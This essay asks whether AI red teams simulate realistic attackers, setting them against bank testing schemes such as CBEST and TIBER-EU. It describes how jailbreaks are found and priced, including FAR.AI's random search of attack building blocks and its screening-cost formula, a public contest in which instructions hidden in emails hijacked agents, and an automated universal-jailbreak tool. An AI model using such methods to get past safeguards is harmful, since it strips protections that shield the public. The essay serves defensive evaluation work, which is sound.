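# Whether AI red teams represent capable attackers or only convenient ones

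## What red teams do in banks and in AI companies

A red team is a group of people, or an automated system, that attacks a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The staff who defend the system are the blue team. Financial regulators oversee such attacks on large banks in Britain and the European Union. Companies that build advanced AI models also use red teams to learn what a hostile person could do with a model or to the company that owns it.

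In both industries, a red team imitates a particular kind of attacker, and its test is good evidence about that kind and much weaker evidence about any other. A bank that holds out against two consultants for a fortnight may not hold out against a criminal gang with a year to work. How much the test shows about the gang depends on how closely the consultants resembled it. So it matters a good deal whether AI red teams imitate the attackers who could do serious harm, or only those who are cheap, quick and safe to imitate. Bank supervisors have worked on the same problem since 2014, and their solution is that somebody must justify the choice of simulated attacker with evidence.

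That justification has two parts, a threat model and threat intelligence. A threat model states who might attack, what they want, what resources they have and which routes they could take. Threat intelligence is evidence about real attackers' aims, abilities and methods. Anyone can write a threat model without threat intelligence, using general knowledge and guesswork, but it may well end up describing attackers whom the testers already know how to imitate.

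### Three kinds of test in AI companies

The term "red teaming" covers three kinds of work in AI companies, each with a different attacker in it.

A capability test measures what harmful work a model can do when it is not refusing, such as how far it can get in breaking into a practice network. The attacker in this case is a future user who can use the model against someone else without being refused, either because the safeguards failed or because the user got hold of a stolen copy. Testers have to match that user's effort. A determined user will try better instructions, connect the model to other software and pay for more computing, and testers who do none of this will underestimate what the model can do. Getting a model's best performance is called elicitation.

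A safeguard test checks whether a user can get past the measures that stop a deployed model from helping with harm. A company may train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. The attacker is a customer, or someone posing as one, who has the same access as any other customer and wants an answer the company does not want to give.

A security test checks whether outsiders or disloyal employees can break into the AI company itself, for instance to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. This is close to what red teams do in banks.

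Success in one kind of test does not carry over to the others. Filters that stop every customer from misusing a model do nothing against a thief who has copied the weights, because the thief can run the model elsewhere without the filters. A company with excellent network security can still sell access to a model whose safeguards a persistent customer can get around. A capability test measures only how much harm the model could do if either defence failed.

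### How attackers differ

Attackers differ in at least six ways that matter for a test, including skill, money and time. Some can find a weakness that nobody has described before, while others can only reuse known ones. Those with more money can buy more tools, computing power and other people's skill. Real attackers may spend months preparing, according to the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's handbook for tests on banks, and they can use that time to learn how obscure internal systems work.

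A red team may have the access of a stranger on the internet, a paying customer, or an employee with an administrator's password. The Bank of England's 2024 guide to the British testing scheme, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, notes the value of simulating highly privileged insiders, since defences inside a network may be weaker than those at its edge.

Honest testers, unlike real criminals, are unwilling to break the law. Contracts under the ECB's framework must prohibit blackmail and threatening or bribing employees, all of which a gang may try in order to get a password.

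Attackers can also try more often than a bank's red team does. Under the ECB's framework, a bank normally undergoes a test every three years, whereas *Managing cyber risk* (Gracie, 2014), the speech that launched the British scheme, described low-level attacks on the financial sector as already continuous. The consequences of a failed attempt also depend on the target. Someone attacking a chatbot's safeguards may be able to fail a hundred times with little consequence, but an intruder in a company network may get only one chance before the defenders lock them out.

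An attacker who lacks one resource can often make up for it with another. Extra time can compensate for a lack of skill, and money can buy access, most simply through a bribe. Testers cannot make all of these trades, so a bank sometimes gives them a leg-up, meaning information or access that a real attacker could have gained with more time or fewer scruples.

With these dimensions in hand, three terms can be given a fixed meaning:

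- A **capable attacker** has the skill, money, time or access to go well beyond casual attempts. An example is a criminal group that employs specialists and studies a bank's payment system for half a year before touching it.
- A **patient attacker** has time and can afford to fail, whatever their skill. Imagine a person of ordinary ability who spends every evening for two months trying to get forbidden help from a chatbot, and who opens a new account whenever the company closes the old one.
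- A **convenient attacker** is a simulated attacker whom the testers chose because the part is cheap, quick or safe to play, and not because evidence points to it. A contractor with two days, a standard account and a list of last year's known attacks would usually qualify.

A convenient attacker need not be weak, because convenience is a reason for choosing an attacker rather than a property of the attacker, as capability and patience are. A company that asks its best researcher to attack its model because she works down the corridor has chosen someone very skilled, but it still has no evidence that anyone like her will attack. The convenient attacker may turn out to be the likely one, but nobody can know that without investigating who is likely to attack.

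### Why banks needed more than penetration tests

Banks were already paying specialists to look for security weaknesses before 2014. In an ordinary penetration test, the specialists examine an agreed system, often in isolation, and report technical flaws and faulty settings. The ECB considers such tests detailed and useful, but objects that they leave out "the full scenario of a targeted attack" on a whole organisation, including its people and procedures. A list of flaws can miss an attack in which each step looks harmless. For example, an employee answers a plausible email, and the intruder then uses that employee's login and a legitimate connection to reach the payment system.

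The same objection appears, almost word for word, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the EU's detailed rules for testing. The European Commission therefore concludes that a bank hiring testers should make sure they can carry out an intelligence-led attack, because experience of penetration tests alone is not enough.

Gracie argued in 2014 that cyber risk "is not a game against nature". Unlike fires and floods, criminals, terrorist organisations and state-sponsored groups have intentions, and their abilities were changing fast. Defence had therefore come to depend less on a hard perimeter and more on detecting intruders and responding to them. A bank learns little about its ability to do this by testing one system in isolation. The authorities had also sent a questionnaire to the largest banks, payment systems, clearing houses and exchanges, but Gracie conceded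 that it was a self-assessment and that supervisors still needed to know how the answers compared with reality.

CREST, the industry body that helped write the new scheme's accreditation standards, describes the scheme's tests as "less constrained" than the others that financial firms were running. Both CREST and the Bank of England had an interest in the scheme's success, and Gracie offered no comparison of the two kinds of test. The argument is based on what attackers are like. It shows that penetration tests leave something out, but it doesn't show that the tests replacing them capture it.

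### CBEST, TIBER-EU and DORA

In June 2013, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended a programme to test and improve the core financial system's resilience to cyber-attack. This led to the British scheme, CBEST, which the Bank launched with the industry in May 2014 and formally on 10 June (Bank of England, 2014). Government and accredited companies would provide intelligence to identify the potential attackers of a particular institution, and testers would then replicate those attackers' techniques against it.

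Participation was voluntary at first, although Gracie expected many firms to take part. CBEST has since become an ordinary tool of supervision. Regulators regularly agree on a list of firms and request a test from each. They can also request one after an incident, and a firm may ask for one itself. The tests have also grown longer. The Bank of England's *CBEST Intelligence-Led Testing* (2016) put the average at six to seven months, and the current edition, the *CBEST Implementation Guide*, puts it at nine to twelve.

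On 2 May 2018, the ECB published a European counterpart, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), which it had developed with the EU's national central banks (ECB, 2018). Authorities and firms could decide whether and when to test. The ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* now lists twenty countries that have adopted the framework, including Norway and Iceland, which are outside the EU.

An EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), then made threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) compulsory for major firms. It has applied since 17 January 2025 (DORA TLPT, *DORA in five pillars*). The law defines TLPT as a test on a firm's critical live systems that copies the methods of real attackers "perceived as posing a genuine cyber threat" (reproduced in Springlex, 2025). Under that wording, being easy to imitate is not enough reason to choose an attacker.

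The Commission adopted the binding technical standards last, in February 2025, and published them on 18 June. They follow TIBER-EU's method, process and structure, and the ECB revised TIBER-EU to match, so a single test can satisfy both. By default, the testing requirement applies to systemically important banks, central counterparties, central securities depositories, the largest trading venues and insurers, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Authorities can exempt a firm whose importance or risk does not justify a test, and they can add firms that are not on the default list.

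### One bank test from start to finish

Five parties take part in a test under TIBER-EU and DORA. CBEST has close equivalents, with slightly different names.

| Party | Who they are | Do they know about the test? | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control team | A few senior staff of the bank, under a control team lead | Yes | Run the test, hire the outside specialists, manage the risks and keep the secret |
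| Blue team | The staff who defend the bank's systems, including those of its suppliers | Not until the attack is over | Defend the bank as on any other day |
| Threat intelligence provider | Specialists from outside the bank | Yes | Find out who might attack the bank and how, and write the scenarios |
| Testers (the red team) | Usually an outside firm | Yes | Plan and carry out the attack |
| Test manager | An official of the authority in charge of testing | Yes | Checks each stage, and can refuse to recognise a test that breaks the rules |

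**Preparation.** The test begins when the authority sends the bank a letter. The bank appoints a control team lead, chooses a code name for the project and, within six months, decides what the test will cover. The scope consists of "critical or important functions", such as settling payments, whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances or interrupt its services. For each system behind those functions, the control team sets at least one flag, an objective that the testers must try to reach, such as gaining the ability to alter a payment record. The bank's board approves the scope, and the control team hires the intelligence provider and the testers. The control team also assesses the risks, because the testers will attack live systems and could crash them or corrupt data.

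**Threat intelligence.** The provider gathers information about the bank as a target, including leaked passwords, exposed software and revealing posts by employees. It also gathers information about the groups that might attack the bank, including their motives and habits. Some authorities supply a general report on threats to the national financial sector as a starting point. The provider then drafts a range of scenarios, each with a named type of attacker, and the control team lead selects at least three after consulting the provider, the testers and the test manager. The authority must approve the resulting report before any attack can start. CBEST's indicative timetable allows about ten weeks for intelligence and about fourteen for penetration testing, so choosing and justifying the attacker is a large share of the work.

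In the active attack phase, the testers turn the scenarios into a plan, which the control team and the authority approve. They then spend at least twelve weeks trying to enter the bank's systems, move through them and reach the flags. They may change their methods when they meet an obstacle, as a real attacker would, and they report to the control team and the test manager every week.

The blue team doesn't know about the test. The Commission reasons that staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, which would make the result misleading. A defender who spots the testers will therefore raise a real alarm, so the control team includes people at the top of the bank's chain for reporting incidents. They can stop the alarm from going further, for instance to the police, without revealing the test to everyone below them. They can also halt the attack at any moment if it threatens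 to do damage.

**Closure.** Once the attack ends, the control team lead tells the blue team what has happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The blue team then writes its own report on what it noticed at each step of the attack. The two sides replay the events together, and the testers explain what else they could have achieved with more time and resources. They also hold a joint exercise, known as purple teaming, in which they can work through alternative attacks or matters the test did not reach.

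At the end, the bank produces a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs, and the authority issues an attestation confirming that the test followed the rules. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure, and the ECB insists that nobody passes or fails. If a bank kept the attack to the minimum of twelve weeks and used the full time allowed or suggested for every other stage, the process would take about fifteen months.

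## Which attackers today's AI red teams simulate

A bank's red team works from an approved document that names the attacker it simulates. With AI tests, outsiders mostly have to infer the attacker from the testers' skill, hours, budget and access. Enough programmes have published these details to allow a rough comparison. Most of these programmes test safeguards by having testers look for a jailbreak, a way to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a category. A jailbreak that works only once would be of little use to someone building a weapon, who would need many answers.

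### Experts with a few hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got the first model to answer questions about biological misuse. Getting such answers from the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

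Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, and safeguards elsewhere can be much weaker. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said the team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break its safeguards against other kinds of harm. The time needed to break the latest models also varied by company, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) later reported that the team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That was a different model and a different subject, so it doesn't show that safeguards have failed to improve since the seven-hour result.

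The attacker in these tests resembles a professional who breaks AI safeguards for a living and has a day to spend on the attack. This attacker is far more skilled than a casual user, and AISI expects that a novice would take much longer. The hours also don't include the time the experts had already spent gaining experience and building tools. The team had been attacking models for two years by the time of Davies's talk, and The New York Times watched four of its experts use custom software to send a chatbot thousands of prompts. A criminal starting from nothing would first have to build up both the experience and the tools.

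Terrorists and criminals would probably have much more trouble finding a skilled person willing to help them than paying one. AISI staff below the senior leadership earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times, or about £80 an hour for someone who works 1,800 hours a year. At that rate, seven hours of expert time costs less than £600.

It is hard to tell whether AISI chose this attacker for convenience. It employs people from British intelligence agencies, works with national security bodies, and keeps much of its research private, so it may know a good deal about real attackers that it doesn't publish. But the published hours are those of AISI's own staff, and AISI gives no evidence with them that a real attacker would have similar skill or would stop after a day. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and expects dedicated adversaries to develop more sophisticated attacks.

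### What $58 buys

FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, measures safeguards in dollars. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the main models of four companies in June and July 2026, through paid interfaces open to any software developer. The researchers started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in any one of five categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

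The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers calculated the headline cost by dividing their spending on each model by the number of jailbreaks found, which gave about $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Those figures imply total spending of only about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it couldn't calculate the cost of finding one directly and used a statistical bound instead. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in every 1,000 such attacks would work. An attacker searching the same way should expect to try more than 300 attacks, at an estimated cost of at least $14,200. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 figure for biology on Grok and Gemini, where its random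 search also found nothing. The bound depends on how much FAR.AI searched, so it can't be used to rank the defences that held.

An average over dozens of jailbreaks is also not quite what an attacker would pay, since one may be enough. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who stops at the first success. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than four, and tests the survivors on about a hundred. In simplified form:

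expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The number of attempts per candidate is 8 + *s* × (103 − 8), where *s* is the share of candidates that survive the first screen. If one in ten survives, the attacker makes about 18 attempts per candidate, compared with 103 without the screen. The correction raises the estimated effort when the successful attacks are minor variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find by chance.

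With the screen, a universal jailbreak in a single category, excluding biology, costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Without it, the cost is $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. Only the attacker's method differs between the two cases, not the safeguards. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyber on Grok, where the second estimate gives $206. Although the prices varied, the order of the models stayed the same at every setting the researchers tried.

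Skill made a larger difference than money. Of the 500 attacks that the red-teamer assembled, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok and 231 (46%) against Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of random combinations of the same building blocks. The red-teamer still found nothing against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But FAR.AI had asked for an even spread across types of attack, and nobody tuned the set to a particular model, which a real expert would have done.

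FAR.AI says that its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that learn from the target's replies because running them across the whole test would have cost too much, even though such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. This attacker is convenient in the strict sense, since cost decided what it could do. The launch post calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", which seems right.

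In other respects, the simulation makes the attacker's job too easy. The $58 price assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and the formula leaves out the possibility that the company closes the account partway through. The researchers also checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. The low price suggests that Grok's safeguards were weak, and a stronger attacker would probably not have found them harder to beat. It does not show what a working weapon, or even correct advice about one, would cost.

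### A crowd with 250,000 attempts

A third programme relied on having many attackers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, invited the public to hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software. In this kind of attack, a stranger hides instructions in an email, a website or some code, and the agent reads them and harms the user, for example by sending their private data elsewhere.

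The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, helped analyse the results. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Participants made roughly 600 attempts each on average, and each model faced roughly 19,000.

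The crowd in a competition is less like a single criminal than like an underground market in which hundreds of people try things and the best methods spread. Such a market is plausible, but CAISI offers no evidence that one exists for agent hijacking, and a contest attracts people who enjoy competing, who may differ from criminals. Outside a competition, the significance of one success in thousands of attempts depends on whether the attacker can practice privately. A criminal who can rehearse on the same model needs only one attack that works, while someone who must try each version on a wary target may never find one.

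In the competition, attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. This is a problem for tests that rely on old, familiar attacks. The benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, applies widely known public jailbreaks and measures how much worse a system behaves under them. It is useful for catching neglected defences, but it simulates an attacker who copies what others have posted, so it is an easy test to pass.

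Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues point out that academic studies usually give every attack the same number of queries and report success rates, even though the computation each attack needs can differ by orders of magnitude. They propose measuring the computation instead, so that readers can judge whether an attack would be worth the computation to an attacker.

### What the companies report

AI companies describe their own tests mainly in system cards, public reports that accompany new models. Anthropic made the largest recent claim about testing effort for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model that it launched in June 2026. Fable was for general use, and Mythos, with fewer restrictions, was for vetted organisations. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other outside groups had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch without finding a universal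 jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). In the system card, Anthropic judged that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

The models were offline within days of the launch. The US government had imposed export controls because of a jailbreak technique, and Anthropic brought the models back around the start of July with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This is consistent with the earlier claim, since a technique can alarm a government without being universal, but it suggests that the absence of a universal jailbreak was not the only thing worth knowing.

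A total of "thousands of hours" also doesn't show what kind of attacker the testers represented. For example, 3,000 hours could mean a thousand people who each tried for three hours, or ten specialists who each worked for 300. The specialists would be much more like a patient criminal gang, because they would have time to learn how the safeguards behave and build on partial successes. The headline claim omits the details a reader would need to tell these cases apart: how many people took part, how long each one worked, what they could see of the defences and what they stood to gain from success. It also gives no reason to think the testers resembled the people most likely to attack.

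In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI describes its internal and external jailbreak testing as rigorous and says it ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The summary of that work doesn't include hours or staff numbers. Elsewhere, OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a real improvement, but a refusal rate is weak evidence of how a model holds up against a person who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has filters and account monitoring in addition to the model's own refusals. These extra defences may be why FAR.AI could not find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the model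 failed to refuse 41% of the requests in OpenAI's own tests. The two results involve different attackers and different amounts of defence, so neither can replace the other.

The $278 figure for Gemini comes from FAR.AI, an outside group that chose which attacker to simulate. The figure is therefore not evidence of how hard Google's own testers tried before release.

Companies may also hear too little from attackers they didn't invite. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that independent researchers have no safe and reliable way to report the jailbreaks they find. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which has an interest in the matter, but the concern is plausible. If outsiders don't report their jailbreaks, a company's record of successful attacks will come mostly from people it chose.

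### When software supplies the patience

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, including defences that had withstood thousands of hours of human bounty work. Bounties pay for successful attacks, so the people who failed had reason to try hard.

The result suggests that hours of human effort are a poor measure of patience. People get bored, repeat one another's ideas and stop when the reward no longer seems worth the effort. Software can continue through failures that would discourage any of them, as long as someone pays for it and the company doesn't block the account. A programme with hundreds of people may therefore log many hours without including a patient attacker.

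AISI's specialists needed skill as well as persistence, because they had to invent the attack first. An ordinary person with two free months might not have managed it. The worry is that a less able attacker who obtained a finished tool could succeed with only money and time.

### Who attacks in a capability test

In a capability test, where the model's safeguards are inactive, simulated attackers differ mainly in their skill and how long they work with the model.

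Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, a November 2026 successor to Mythos 5, used specialists. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. Teams had 16 hours to work with the model's help on one of two research scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. However, no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

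These testers resemble a small group of trained scientists with two days to work. They are far more skilled than the lone amateur in many discussions of bioterrorism, but they have much less time than a serious weapons programme, which would have months. The teams reported significant operational problems with the software around the model, most of which a group with half a year would presumably solve in the first week. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, doubts that this method would show in advance when someone will learn to work around the models' remaining weaknesses.

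AISI's hardest network test has no human attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off. The network had strong security controls, and AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

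The test simulates an attacker with an unrestricted model, a few hundred dollars and no particular expertise. A capable attacker would do better by adding human judgement and better tools. But the network had no blue team, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The test therefore shows that an attacker with little money or expertise can get surprisingly far when nobody is defending the network, but not how the same attacker would fare against people who notice and respond.

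### The programmes side by side

| Programme | Who attacked | Effort or cost | Access and reward | Outcome | Closest real attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, two models six months apart | Government experts | 10 minutes, then over 7 hours | Cooperation with the companies; salary | Universal jailbreak for biology on both | A professional with a free day |
| Timm and colleagues, random search | Software | About $58 and $278 per jailbreak; bound of $14,200 for two other models | Ordinary paid access; no prize | Two models broken, two not | A low-effort user with a good toolkit |
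| Timm and colleagues, guided search | One experienced red-teamer | 500 attacks | Ordinary paid access; no prize | Same two models broken far more often | An expert who doesn't adapt to the target |
| CAISI, agent hijacking | Over 400 members of the public | Over 250,000 attempts | Public competition | All 13 models beaten at least once | A loose market of attackers |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch (Quartz) | US government, AISI and others | Thousands of hours | Early access; reward not stated | No universal jailbreak | Unclear without hours per person |
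| Mythos 5.2 biology exercise (Mowshowitz) | Teams of specialists | 16 hours | Help from the model | Much faster work, low feasibility | Trained scientists with two days |
| AISI, Zero Energy | The model alone | Median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra | Safeguards off; no defenders | Two models succeeded in every completed run | An unskilled user of an unrestricted model |

Several of these attackers are skilled, and one is a very large group, but none is clearly a skilled group that spends months on a single target. The pre-launch testers of Fable 5 might have come close, but the public total isn't enough to tell whether they did.

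### Two critiques of AI red teaming

Two papers from 2025 object to this situation on different grounds. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (September 2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and urges the two professions to merge. It recommends that AI red teams adopt the established structure cyber red teams use to imitate realistic adversaries and agree on formal rules of engagement. Cyber red teams can also learn from AI red teams, because AI systems fail in unfamiliar ways and often contain flaws that cannot simply be patched.

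*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (July 2025) focuses more on what the testers attack. Red teaming began in the military as a way to think critically about an organisation's plans and assumptions. The paper argues that in AI it has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models. It proposes that teams drawn from several professions test both the model and the whole system around it, including the people who build and use it.

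A company could address one of these critiques and not the other. It could study real extortion gangs and imitate one faithfully but confine the attack to a chat window, which would address only the first paper's critique. Or it could address only the second paper's by examining its staff, suppliers and customer accounts with testers chosen because they were available. Bank tests try to address both by basing the attacker on threat intelligence and targeting the bank's critical functions.

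Both papers argue a position and don't measure how common the faults are. The first objection fits the record well. For example, FAR.AI cites cases in which lone attackers, terrorist groups and states have used AI models, but it doesn't derive its simulated attacker from any of them. The second objection fits less well than it did in 2025, because hijacking contests and simulated networks now test more than the model's answers in a chat. But the safeguard tests with the best figures on effort still mostly involve getting a model to say something.

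### Where the charge holds

Red teams that test safeguards do not imitate only weak attackers, but convenience does seem to shape their choices. AISI's experts are probably more skilled than most people who try to misuse a chatbot, and FAR.AI's simple search may resemble what many real attackers do, if most of them spend little. The published programmes give little evidence for their choice of attacker, and testers seem to limit effort to suit their own budgets and working days.

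The choice of attacker matters most when the attack fails. If a low-budget attacker succeeds, as one did against Grok 4.5, the convenience of the test hardly weakens the finding, because richer and more patient attackers can do the same thing. In FAR.AI's test, the attacks on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but the attacker didn't adapt, so the results don't show whether either model would resist one who does.

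Capability tests represent capable attackers better on access, because the model doesn't refuse, and, in biology, on skill, because specialists are more demanding users than amateurs. They are weaker on time, since sixteen hours is a length convenient for busy scientists. AISI acknowledges that its own tests may generally underestimate what models can do.

Too little is public to judge whether security tests simulate capable attackers. All the programmes in the table attack a model or use one to attack something else, and none tries to break into the company that owns the model. AI companies may well run such tests privately, as banks do. But simulating an unrealistic attacker would be most dangerous here, because stolen weights come without the filters. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Those actors also have the most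 reason to steal it and are the hardest to imitate, partly because few testers can simulate a state attacker.

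## What bank tests have found, and where the comparison with AI fails

Bank testers regularly simulate state attackers, which AI companies seem to find hard to do. The Bank of England (2025) reviewed 13 CBEST assessments, in which the most common simulated attackers were highly capable states, organised criminal groups and malicious insiders. The usual scenarios involved a compromised supplier, a deceived employee or a disloyal employee.

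The Bank identified 469 successful tactics across the 13 assessments, an average of 36 each. A tactic here is a step in an attack, such as stealing a password or moving from one computer to another, not a complete break-in. The total also leaves out failed attempts, so 36 successes in 40 attempts count the same as 36 in 400, even though the defence was much weaker in the first case.

Most of the weaknesses behind these successes were basic. Some firms had not installed updates that fix known flaws. Staff chose weak passwords or kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Firms also gave accounts more access than their owners needed, and tuned their monitoring so poorly that it missed the early stages of an attack.

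### The same weaknesses three years running

Anyone who had read the previous two annual reports would have recognised much of this list.

| Weakness | Bank of England, 2023 | Bank of England, 2024 | Bank of England, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Available in internal files that were easy to reach | Weak, or in plain text | Weak, or in plain text and spreadsheets |
| Second proof of identity at login | Missing on critical systems | Missing on critical systems and some administrator logins | Recommended, but not on the list of weaknesses |
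| Updates and settings | Insecure settings | Insecure settings, missing updates | Insecure settings, missing updates |
| Barriers inside the network | Too few | Too few | Too few |
| Detection | Too few records of activity | Poorly tuned monitoring | Poorly tuned monitoring |
| Staff | Too much sensitive detail in job descriptions and on social media | The same, and susceptibility to phishing | The same, and helpdesks that did not check callers |

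The reports describe common problems without giving the number of firms that had each one, so they can't show whether a problem is becoming rarer. The repeated findings suggest that publishing the lessons has not been enough to get other firms to act on them before their own tests. They don't prove that firms leave faults unrepaired after a test, because each report covers only the firms in that year's cycle.

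In 2024, the Bank of England reported that some firms had noticed the testers but failed to contain them. Some also lacked suitable channels for coordinating their response, which can let an intruder follow the defenders' plans. An ordinary penetration test would probably have missed both problems, because nobody is trying to throw the tester out.

As part of CBEST, firms also rate their own ability to gather and use threat intelligence, and planning was among their lowest-scoring areas in all three years. In 2025, firms exceeded their targets in every area, but the Bank of England still warned that their intelligence might not match what the business needed. An AI company could easily have the same problem if one department writes a careful threat model and another designs the tests without using it.

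### Strong attackers and easy routes

This record is slightly awkward for intelligence-led testing. Specialists spend weeks researching the methods of hostile states, and then testers imitating those states get in using a badly stored password. The banks may not have needed such an elaborate attacker to discover that weakness.

One explanation is that capable attackers also behave this way, taking the easiest route that works. A state has little reason to use a rare, secret software flaw against a bank that has left a password exposed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supplied supporting examples for the 2025 report. Volt Typhoon, a highly capable group that targets critical infrastructure in the United States, relies on valid login details and on tools already present in the victim's network. Scattered Spider, a criminal group, has talked helpdesk staff into resetting passwords.

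The other explanation is that almost any attacker would have succeeded against the banks. The NCSC also recalls WannaCry, the malicious software that caused severe damage worldwide in 2017 by exploiting a flaw for which an update was already available. The attack did not depend on studying its victims for months. If a bank has faults of that kind, a much cheaper test could have found them.

Both explanations can be true of the same test. The difference would appear once the bank closed the easy route, because a capable attacker would look for a harder one and a weak attacker would give up. A tester who succeeds easily never has to show which they would do, although the discussion after the attack can give the bank some idea.

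In its 2023 report, the Bank of England found that firms with securely configured basic systems disrupted the simpler attacks of lower-skilled simulated attackers. Firms with mature security were also more likely to disrupt the most sophisticated or persistent attackers. The Bank gives no figures for either finding, but together they suggest that simulating a capable attacker is worth the expense mainly at banks with good basic security, where a weak attacker fails and only a stronger one can discover whether another way in exists. If the basics are poor, nearly any attacker gets in, so simulating a state adds little.

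AI safeguards seem to follow the same pattern. FAR.AI's low-resource attacker was enough to show that Grok 4.5's safeguards were weak, but not to determine how strong Claude Fable 5's are.

A list of basic weaknesses can also make an attack look easier than it was. A password in a spreadsheet is useless to someone who cannot get into the network, find the spreadsheet and use the password without raising an alarm. Each step may be simple, but linking a dozen of them over twelve weeks without being caught may take considerable skill. A bank red team's strength probably comes more from its freedom to choose a route, such as phoning the helpdesk or going through a supplier, than from technical brilliance.

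### Objections to the bank tests

Rowe's *Bank of England on cyber defences* quotes Carl Hunt, a director at the consultancy Beyond Blue, who calls CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and finds it striking that many of the same problems have lasted for years. Hunt would combine the tests with automated testing of defences and closer tracking of repairs. Hunt's firm advises on resilience and so may benefit from such work, but the objection is sound, because a test that ends in March cannot find a server misconfigured in April.

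The regulators largely accept this. In the 2025 report, they describe good security as a continuous effort, ask firms to find the causes behind individual faults, and want evidence that repairs have reduced the risk. This advice covers how firms should use the results, but the tests themselves remain snapshots. Automated checks can run every night, but they won't show whether frightened staff can contain a human intruder who changes plans.

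The tests also take a lot of time and specialist labour. A CBEST lasts nine to twelve months, and 13 assessments can cover only a small part of the British financial sector. In 2024 the regulators introduced a complementary scheme, STAR-FS, to extend threat-led testing to more firms. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee acknowledges that the cost of cyber resilience in general can be a significant barrier to growth for smaller firms. Such a firm would probably do better to fix weak passwords and missing updates before paying for a test that simulates a state attacker.

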